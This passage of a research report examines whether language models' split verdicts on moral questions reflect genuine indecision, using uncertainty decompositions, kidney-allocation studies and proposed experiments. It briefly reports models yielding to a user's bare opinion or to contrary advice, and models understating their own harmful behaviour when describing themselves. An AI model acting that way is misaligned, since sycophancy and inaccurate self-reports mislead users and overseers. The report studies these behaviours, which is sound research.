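The improvement in alignment is also hard to interpret. Added randomness may have helped only by making one-sided models less extreme, as with a higher temperature on the Reddit dilemmas. That can't be the whole explanation, because dropout switched Qwen3-8B from usually saving the smaller group to usually saving the larger one.

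In a separate check, three annotators judged 100 scenarios. Dropout reduced Qwen3-1.7B's mean squared error against their average choices from 0.369 to 0.263. But if the choices are coded as 0 and 1, answering 0.5 every time would give an error of at most 0.25.

A simpler result from the same study gives more direct evidence about the source of the spread. People strongly preferred to save more lives but were much less decided about whether the car should swerve or stay on course. Most models were about equally confident on both dimensions, and confidence varied more between models than between dimensions. If the models' spreads mirrored human disagreement, the models should have been less confident where people were divided.

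### Clarifying the question

A model's verdicts can also vary because the question is ambiguous. In the method that Hou and colleagues propose, a language model writes several clarifications of a question, and the model under test answers the question with each one added. The clarifications are the members:

total entropy = average entropy after clarification + mutual information between verdict and clarification

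Hou and colleagues tested factual questions, but we can construct a moral example. "Is medical testing on animals wrong?" could refer to testing a cancer drug on mice or a hay fever remedy on dogs. Suppose these meanings are equally likely, and that the model's answer is "wrong" 25 percent of the time for the mice and 95 percent of the time for the dogs. The average is 60 percent, which gives a total entropy of 0.971 bits. The average entropy after clarification is 0.549 bits, so the other 0.422 bits are attributed to the question's ambiguity. On this account, over two-fifths of the model's apparent indecision would disappear if the user specified which test they meant.

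Hou and colleagues call the 0.422 bits aleatoric and treat the remaining 0.549 bits as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. They acknowledge that this departs from the traditional definition and assumes that ambiguity is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty. That assumption may be reasonable for factual questions, but it fails for moral ones if the target is a random person's verdict. Participants in the kidney study disagreed even though the patients were fully described. The 0.549 bits could therefore include human disagreement and bias from the format as well as the model's indecision.

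Clarifications can also answer part of a moral question instead of explaining what it means. "Assume that a mouse's pain matters as much as a person's" is worded as a clarification, but it settles much of what people disagree about. For the agent who draws a moral theory at the start of each conversation, clarifications that name the theories would cause all 0.971 bits to be counted as ambiguity and none as the agent's moral uncertainty. To prevent this, researchers would have to restrict the clarifications to facts about the case.

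The formula also divides the entropy of the answers averaged over clarifications, which may differ from the spread we want to explain. If the model says "wrong" 60 percent of the time when asked the plain question but 80 percent of the time on average after clarification, the formula divides the entropy of the 80/20 distribution, not the 60/40 spread we want to explain. A researcher should check that the two distributions match before dividing the uncertainty.

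In tests with GPT-3.5, mutual information scored 0.717 at identifying ambiguous questions, and a version of total entropy scored 0.549. The mutual information score rose to 0.898 with the data set's own clarifications, so the method's performance depends heavily on who writes the clarifications.

*From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) argues that measuring ambiguity from a model's answers underestimates it when the model gives the same answer to two different meanings, and overestimates it when rewording the question changes the answer but not the meaning. Both problems are likely with moral questions. For example, a chat model post-trained to condemn all animal testing would say "wrong" about both the mice and the dogs, so the mutual information would be zero even though the question was still ambiguous.

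Nahum and colleagues therefore ignore the answers. They group the clarifications by meaning, estimate how likely each meaning is and calculate the entropy of the meanings. Across three data sets and several models, this method identified ambiguous questions slightly better than the best method that used answers (0.633 compared with 0.609). The entropy also tended to be less correlated with estimates of the model's epistemic uncertainty. Researchers can use the method to detect that a moral question is ambiguous, but not to measure how much of a 60/40 spread comes from the ambiguity, because it doesn't use the verdicts.

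Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, instead look for the source of a model's uncertainty in its answers. When asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, a model sometimes named Robert Borden, who served until July, and sometimes Arthur Meighen, who succeeded him. A second model reads ten such answers and attributes their differences to an ambiguous question, missing knowledge or both. If a chat model's condemnations of animal testing all mentioned hay fever and its defences all mentioned cancer, the likely cause would be the question's ambiguity. But if the answers all described the same experiment and weighed the animals' pain differently, neither cause would fit well, so a moral version of the method would need a category for conflicting values.

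### A judge's ignorance and the experts' disagreement

Developers increasingly use language models instead of human experts to judge the outputs of other models. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates a judge's ignorance of the experts' views from disagreement among the experts. Learning from pairs of answers also does this, but Lail's method doesn't require retraining the judge. It needs only the judge's prediction and some human labels. The distinction is useful to developers because paying for more expert labels reduces only the ignorance.

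The members here are the possible ways the experts might divide. The method treats the judge's prediction as if it were a certain number of human labels. It estimates that number, called trust, from features such as how similar an item is to ones the experts have already labelled. It then adds the real labels. Suppose a judge predicts 60/40 on a moral question, its prediction is worth five labels, and the labels that come in also split 60/40. The formulas then give these values in bits:

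| Real labels | Total entropy | Aleatoric: disagreement | Epistemic: ignorance of the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.971 | 0.842 | 0.129 |
| 10 | 0.971 | 0.925 | 0.046 |
| 100 | 0.971 | 0.964 | 0.007 |

Total entropy stays the same while the epistemic part almost disappears. A developer who looked only at the total would keep buying labels for a question that people will go on disagreeing about.

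Lail first tested the method on 500 imaginary three-sided dice, because their true probabilities were known exactly. A GPT-5.6 model predicted how each die would land from a description that could be anything from uninformative to almost complete. The method also used up to ten rolls in place of labels. Its aleatoric estimate correlated at 0.45 with the true unpredictability of the dice and at −0.12 with the size of the prediction error. The epistemic estimate correlated at 0.08 with the unpredictability and at 0.66 with the error. As the number of rolls increased, the epistemic estimate fell by 73 percent, while the aleatoric estimate stayed within 5 percent of its true value.

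The judge's stated confidence was a poor indicator of its accuracy. It averaged 90.9 out of 100 when the description contained no information and 14.8 when the description was so informative that the judge made almost no error.

Lail's other test used ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which 100 annotators per pair said whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. The method chose a tenth of the 3,113 pairs to receive more labels. Choosing by epistemic uncertainty removed 15.0 units of error, 83 percent more than the 8.2 removed by choosing by total entropy. Choosing at random removed 8.3 units, so total entropy did no better than chance.

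However, the 83 percent figure came from an exploratory comparison. The comparison Lail had planned used a different version of the score and was inconclusive. Choosing the pairs with the fewest labels removed 14.3 units, which is statistically indistinguishable from 15.0. The judge was about equally reliable on all the pairs, so the method had little information to use besides the number of labels.

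The dice example shows that the two kinds of uncertainty can be separated when the target is explicit and some labels are available. But a moral version would, like learning from pairs, measure the model's ignorance of other people's verdicts, not its indecision about what is right.

The aleatoric part would also combine two things that we have tried to keep apart. For numerical ratings, Lail divides the variance into three:

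total variance = variation within each annotator + disagreement between annotators + ignorance of the average rating

Separating the first two terms would require repeated ratings from the same people, as in the kidney study. Lail doesn't need to separate them, because collecting more labels doesn't reduce either one.

### Whether the two-way split breaks down

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, argue that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is too limited for chatbots. Their first objection is that its definitions contradict each other. Suppose a model has concluded that either all Americans condemn animal testing or none do, with equal probability. If epistemic uncertainty is disagreement between the remaining possibilities, it is at its maximum, 1 bit. Other researchers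 define it by how many possibilities remain. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, question whether mutual information, which measures that disagreement, is suitable. Kirchhof and colleagues point out that under Wimmer and Sale's axioms, this model's epistemic uncertainty would be close to its minimum, since it has ruled out every share except 0 and 100 percent. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the model has learned a lot but its prediction still depends entirely on which possibility is true, which it could learn by asking one American.

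Researchers also disagree about what makes uncertainty irreducible. Some include any error that the best model of a given type would still make, while others include only what no model could predict from the input. The difference matters for surveys that read a moral verdict from a single token. If step-by-step reasoning would resolve a model's uncertainty, then under the first definition that uncertainty is irreducible only when the model must answer without reasoning first.

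Kirchhof and colleagues add that estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty often measure nearly the same thing in practice. In one comparison of many methods for image classification, the rank correlations between the two estimates ranged from 0.8 to 0.999. Whether an uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic can also change during a conversation. If a user asks whether animal testing is wrong, a chatbot can reduce its uncertainty about the user's meaning by asking what the animals are for, but that uncertainty is irreducible in a survey that allows only a one-word answer. Kirchhof and colleagues cite the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who concluded that the labels only indicate which uncertainties a modeller intends to reduce.

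Inconsistent usage supports the complaint. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) labels confident mistakes "epistemic" and admissions of ignorance "aleatoric" in its instructions for classifying wrong answers. Under this report's definitions, an admission of ignorance is the clearest sign of epistemic uncertainty.

The correlations are weaker evidence against the distinction itself. Different quantities can rise together, as height and weight do, and obscure questions may also divide people. Lail's dice show that the estimates can vary separately when the underlying quantities do. Kirchhof and colleagues also accept that the terms are useful in some settings, including training, as long as researchers say exactly what they mean by them.

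Taparia and colleagues accept the criticism and replace the two categories with three sources of uncertainty: the input, the model's knowledge and the random sampling of answers. They measure each by varying one source and holding the others fixed, and they don't expect the three to add up to a total. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) starts instead from the decision a prediction is meant to inform and how bad it would be to get it wrong.

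In *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) keep the distinction but define uncertainty as epistemic if some experiment we can perform would reduce it, and as effectively aleatoric otherwise. They therefore object to Hou and colleagues calling a question's ambiguity aleatoric while also recommending that the user remove it with a clarification.

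One advantage of this definition for moral verdicts is that researchers can run tests instead of arguing over labels. They could reverse the options, describe the experiment on the animals in more detail, supply facts about the animals' pain or give the model time to reason, and measure how much the entropy falls each time.

But a fall in entropy doesn't always mean that the model has gained relevant information. Telling it to answer as a vegan nurse would narrow the spread without giving it any information about animal testing. A user's bare opinion might also narrow the spread, since one easily swayed Hermes-3 in the peanut cookie case. Added text reduces moral uncertainty only if it is relevant to whether the act is wrong, and people who disagree about morality will sometimes disagree about what is relevant.

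## Whether the model acts as if it were undecided

People who can't decide whether animal testing is wrong usually show it in their behavior. They may decline to give a verdict, ask what the animals are used for, or suggest postponing the experiment. Someone who is sure either way has little reason to do any of this. On the functional account of credence, such behavior is part of being undecided. It may therefore distinguish one undecided agent from a crowd of confident speakers whose verdicts have the same spread as the agent's.

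| What an undecided agent does | Test | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Declines to choose | Offer "I can't decide" beside the two verdicts | A settled view that both options are equally good, or a learned neutrality |
| Asks for relevant facts | Let the model ask a question before it answers | A learned habit of asking for clarification, or a firm principle whose application depends on the facts |
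| Prefers reversible or compromise actions | Offer a six-month pause as well as approval and cancellation | General caution, or a firm view that compromise is fair |
| Hedges in proportion to its doubt | Check whether its written advice hedges more on questions where its verdicts are more evenly split | The same cautious phrases on every moral topic |
| Changes its mind when given a good argument | Compare a good argument with a poor one of the same length | Deference to the user |

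The preference for reversible actions follows from weighing the possible mistakes. Suppose an agent loses 10 units by approving a wrongful experiment or cancelling an acceptable one, and 2 units by pausing in either case. An agent with a credence of 0.6 that the experiment is wrong expects to lose 6 units by approving it, 4 by cancelling it and 2 by pausing, so it pauses. An agent with a credence of 0.99 expects to lose only 0.1 by cancelling, so it cancels, and an equally confident defender of the experiment approves it for the same reason. A crowd of such confident critics and defenders would therefore never choose to pause, even if it were evenly divided.

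### Hedging as a learned style

Most of these signs share one confound, which is that post-training can teach a model when to hedge. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* describes an experiment that trained a model to write a marker of uncertainty while reasoning about factual questions. A correct answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it. A wrong answer earned 0 with the marker and lost 2 points without it. If p is the chance of being right, and the marker doesn't affect the answer, using it pays when

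3.5p > 5p − 2 × (1 − p)

which means when p is below about 0.57. If the penalty had been 5 points instead of 2, the threshold would have been about 0.77. The model would then have learned to hedge more often without being any less sure of its answers.

Training can also make hedging more informative. In the same work, a model that stated a confidence of c received a reward of 2c − c² if it was right and −c² if it was wrong. If its chance of being right is p, its average reward is 2pc − c², which is highest when c equals p. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy hardly changed.

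Both rewards require an answer key. Contested moral questions don't have one, so raters' preferences are likely to take its place. If raters like humble answers, a model could learn to sound torn about a question on which its verdict never varies. It could also learn to sound sure when its verdicts split evenly, if raters like clear answers.

### Who gets the kidney

Dickerson and colleagues tested whether models decline to choose when they have the option. In every dilemma, two patients need the only available kidney. The study covered nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro, usually at a temperature of 1.

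The main set had 14 pairs of patients from an earlier study of people. The descriptions gave each patient's age, daily drinks and number of dependants. Nine pairs differed in only one of these, and the other five required a trade-off. Each model worked through all 14 pairs in one conversation, and the researchers repeated this 60 times. When only age or drinking differed, the models, like most people, generally favoured the younger patient or the lighter drinker. They disagreed more about dependants. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, tended to prefer the patient with fewer.

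Dickerson and colleagues also compared the models with 289 people on all 28 pairings of eight patient profiles. People gave more weight to age than to drinking, while many models did the reverse. The two DeepSeek models favoured the younger patient regardless of drinking or health. On pairs from Boerstler and colleagues' study, models agreed with people when one patient was clearly the better choice. On controversial pairs, most models often favoured the patient whom most people rejected. These consistent differences suggest that the models rank the patients by different priorities, rather than being undecided where people are.

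To measure indecision, the researchers repeated the 14 dilemmas with a third option, "Flip a coin". People used it in dilemmas of every kind, but models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, though still much less than people. The researchers then replaced the coin with four other options, each based on a different idea of what indecision is:

- "Both patients deserve the kidney"
- "Neither patient deserves the kidney"
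- "Both patients are too similar"
- "I need more information"

The models rarely chose any of these either, although the wording made some difference to Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

An agent torn between two values might reasonably reject "I need more information", because another fact about the patients wouldn't settle whether having dependants should count. People can also choose a coin flip out of conviction. When DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B had no memory of the earlier dilemmas, each chose the coin every time for one pair of patients who differed only in drinking. That looks more like a firm view that this difference shouldn't matter than like doubt.

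### Split verdicts without coin flips

A model that avoids the coin could still be undecided if its verdicts varied between runs. The study measured this variation in the version with only two options. In 101 of the 126 combinations of nine models and 14 dilemmas, the model chose the same patient all 60 times. The less favoured patient received 20 percent or more of the choices in only seven combinations. Most combinations therefore had hardly any spread to explain. The models may have been decided, or they may have been unsure and given the same best guess every time.

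Gemini 1.5 Pro produced one of the few real splits, 48 to 52, when it had to choose between two non-drinkers aged 32, one with one dependant and the other with two. In smaller tests of ten runs, it split 5 to 5 at temperature 0 and 4 to 6 at temperature 2. Yet at those two temperatures it never chose to flip a coin in any dilemma. An agent who recognised that it was undecided about this pair could easily have said so. The result fits noise or a mixture of confident speakers better, but training that discourages neutral answers could also explain it. For the other models, Dickerson and colleagues report coin flips as totals across all the dilemmas, so we can't tell whether these models chose the coin on the pairs where their choices split.

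A high rate of coin flips wouldn't settle whether a model is undecided either. At temperature 2, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 almost always chose the coin, but much of their output was gibberish.

Fine-tuning also easily changed how often models flipped the coin. Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people who could flip the coin instead of choosing. None of the models used the coin before training, and all used it often afterwards. More than 60 percent of their flips were in cases where the person had chosen, and they didn't flip in more than 75 percent of the cases where the person had. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that the models hadn't learned when indecision is appropriate. That may be right, but some mismatch is unavoidable. If people flipped the coin in a random quarter of cases, a model that flipped it equally often would make 75 percent of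 its flips where people had chosen, and would miss 75 percent of the cases where people had flipped.

### Describing one's own answers

Undecided people can often say so, so we might ask a model how often it would call animal testing wrong in 100 separate conversations. Liu and colleagues collected written percentages, but these describe how groups of people divide, so they don't answer this question.

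In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to predict features of their own answers, such as whether they would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. One task was to predict the answer's second letter. If a model asked to name an animal outputs "cat" 60 percent of the time, "bear" 30 percent and "bat" 10 percent, it should predict "a" 70 percent of the time.

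Before this training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. Afterwards, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 percent of the time on new tasks, while GPT-4o, trained on the same records of Llama's behaviour, predicted Llama's correctly only 31.8 percent of the time. On one task, the average error in Llama's predicted frequencies also fell from 23.0 to 8.7, even though its training examples contained only its most likely answers.

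Binder and colleagues interpret this as introspection. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) offers another explanation, that two models may predict themselves better than each other simply because they have different training data or built-in tendencies. The advantage also disappeared on a task close to our question. When predicting whether Llama would change its answer after the user asked "Are you sure?", Llama was right 74.5 percent of the time and GPT-4o 76.5 percent. Llama therefore showed no special knowledge of how firmly it would hold to an answer.

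Models without such training are poor at describing the range of answers they might give. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, sampled 50 answers to each of several thousand factual questions and asked the same models to summarise all the answers they might give. An accurate summary should help a second model fill in missing words in a new answer as well as the 50 samples do. The summaries did not consistently help more than the model's single most likely answer, even when the model reasoned first. They improved when the model was given 10 or 20 of its own answers first.

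Some of the hedging in these summaries was also misplaced. For 36 percent of questions, Qwen2.5 72B offered several possible answers after reasoning, although its samples all agreed. A model that writes "I'm torn about this" may likewise give the same verdict in every sample.

A model's self-description may be accurate only because it fits AI models in general. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer under pressure. Across nine sets of tests, predictions from a general description had a correlation of only 0.04 with the models' behaviour. Showing the models the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but predictions about "capable AI agents in general" did at least as well (0.28), and so did other models' predictions about themselves (0.35). When the behaviour was harmful, models predicted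 less of it for themselves than for AI agents in general. None of the tests concerned verdicts on contested moral questions, but there too we should treat a model's estimate of its own verdicts as self-knowledge only if it predicts those verdicts better than the model's estimate for AI assistants in general does.

On the mixture reading, different speakers answer in different conversations. A confident critic should expect to say "wrong" in all 100 conversations and a confident defender in none, so the estimates would cluster near 100 and 0. An undecided agent who knew its own habits would instead say about 60 each time.

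### Changing an answer

Openness to argument is only a sign of indecision if a model is more open when it is less sure. Gemma met this condition in the latitude experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, but contrary advice had too much influence. The researchers told Gemma how often the fictitious adviser was right, so they could calculate how it should have responded. If the advice contradicts the first answer and the adviser is right with probability a,

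new odds of the first answer = old odds × (1 − a) / a

When a is 0.5, the advice is worthless and shouldn't change the odds. But when Gemma couldn't see its first answer, it usually switched after such advice if its initial confidence was below 0.77. Across all levels of accuracy, contrary advice moved its confidence 2.6 times as far as it should have under the formula, and supporting advice 1.1 times as far. A model that abandons a moral verdict when a user disagrees may therefore be oversensitive to contradiction, as the easily swayed model in the peanut cookie case seemed to be.

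Gemma was less likely to switch its answer after contrary advice when it could see its own first answer. It switched 85 percent of the time when that answer was hidden and 39 percent when it was visible. When the researchers attributed the first answer to another model, Gemma switched about equally often whether the answer was visible (33.2 percent) or hidden (31.3 percent). Attributing a verdict to someone else can therefore remove the model's tendency to stick to it, at least on factual questions.

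### An experiment within one conversation

A decisive experiment would give the model a verdict on animal testing and then check whether the opposite view still influenced what it did. Researchers could prepare one conversation in which the Assistant has answered "wrong" and another in which it has answered "not wrong". They would plant both verdicts, as Huang and Cai did, and continue each conversation in many separate branches, so that no measurement affected another:

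- **Hedging:** The model advises a friend who is unsure whether to sign a petition against animal testing. Raters who don't know the verdict judge how much weight the advice gives to each side.
- **Changed stakes:** A student can take a summer job in an animal-testing laboratory or one in an office. The model says how much more the laboratory would have to pay before it would recommend that job.
- **Openness to revision:** The user presents a good argument against the verdict, a poor argument of the same length, or a bare opinion, and asks again.

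The question about pay can be turned into an estimate of credence. In a further branch, the researchers would tell the model to assume that the testing is wrong. Suppose it then wants an extra $10,000, and that it would want nothing extra if the testing were acceptable. An agent who weighs the two possibilities by its credence should want

extra pay = credence that the testing is wrong × $10,000

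With a credence of 0.6, that is $6,000, whichever verdict the agent has just given. If nothing else influences the answers, the readings predict:

| Reading | Extra pay after "wrong" | Extra pay after "not wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Indecision | About $6,000 | About $6,000 |
| Mixture of confident speakers | $10,000 | $0 |
| Contestedness | $10,000 in 60 percent of branches, otherwise $0 | The same |
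| Noise | An amount unrelated to the 60/40 split | The same amount |

The average is $6,000 after both verdicts under indecision and contestedness, so the researchers would need to look at individual answers.

To test revision, suppose the good argument divides the odds of "wrong" by four. A credence of 0.6 then falls to 0.27, which reverses the verdict, while a credence of 0.99 falls only to 0.96. The poor argument should have much less effect on either agent. The difference between the two arguments' effects measures openness to reasons, and any change after the bare opinion measures deference.

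After answering "wrong", an undecided agent might ask for $10,000 just to be consistent with its verdict. If the opposite view still affected its advice despite this pull towards consistency, that would be good evidence of indecision. If the opposite view had no effect, the speaker could be confident, or the model could just have a habit of sticking to the transcript.

Attributing the verdict to another assistant should remove the pull, but it would also stop the verdict from showing who is speaking now. An undecided agent should then ask for about $6,000 every time, while a mixture should sometimes ask for $10,000 and sometimes for $0.

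The table's prediction for a mixture also depends on one verdict revealing enough about the speaker to shape later advice. Dickerson and colleagues' results make this doubtful. They showed models 20 kidney decisions by one person and asked them to predict that person's next 20. When the coin wasn't an option, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 60.5 to 57.2 percent with those examples, and no model gained more than 6 points. A small neural network trained on the same 20 decisions reached 82 percent. If a model can't keep the speakers in a mixture apart, its answers could look like those of one undecided agent.

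This experiment would also fail to detect the agent who draws a moral theory for each conversation, if it used that theory for advice as well as verdicts. Another agent might be unsure what is right but refuse to weigh moral possibilities by their probability, so its answer about pay wouldn't reveal its credence.

To control for hedging as a style, researchers should use many questions of four kinds, covering every combination of whether the model's verdicts are split and whether people disagree. If the model hedged and asked for intermediate amounts equally on all four kinds, a learned style would be the most likely explanation. If it did so mainly where people disagreed, it would probably be responding to how contested the question was. If it did so mainly where its own verdicts were split, even on questions where people agree, indecision would be the best explanation of the spread. If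 it did so even where its verdicts were unanimous and people agreed, but not on clear-cut cases such as torturing a cat for fun, it would be undecided about some questions on which it always gives the same verdict, and the spread would be a poor measure of its indecision.
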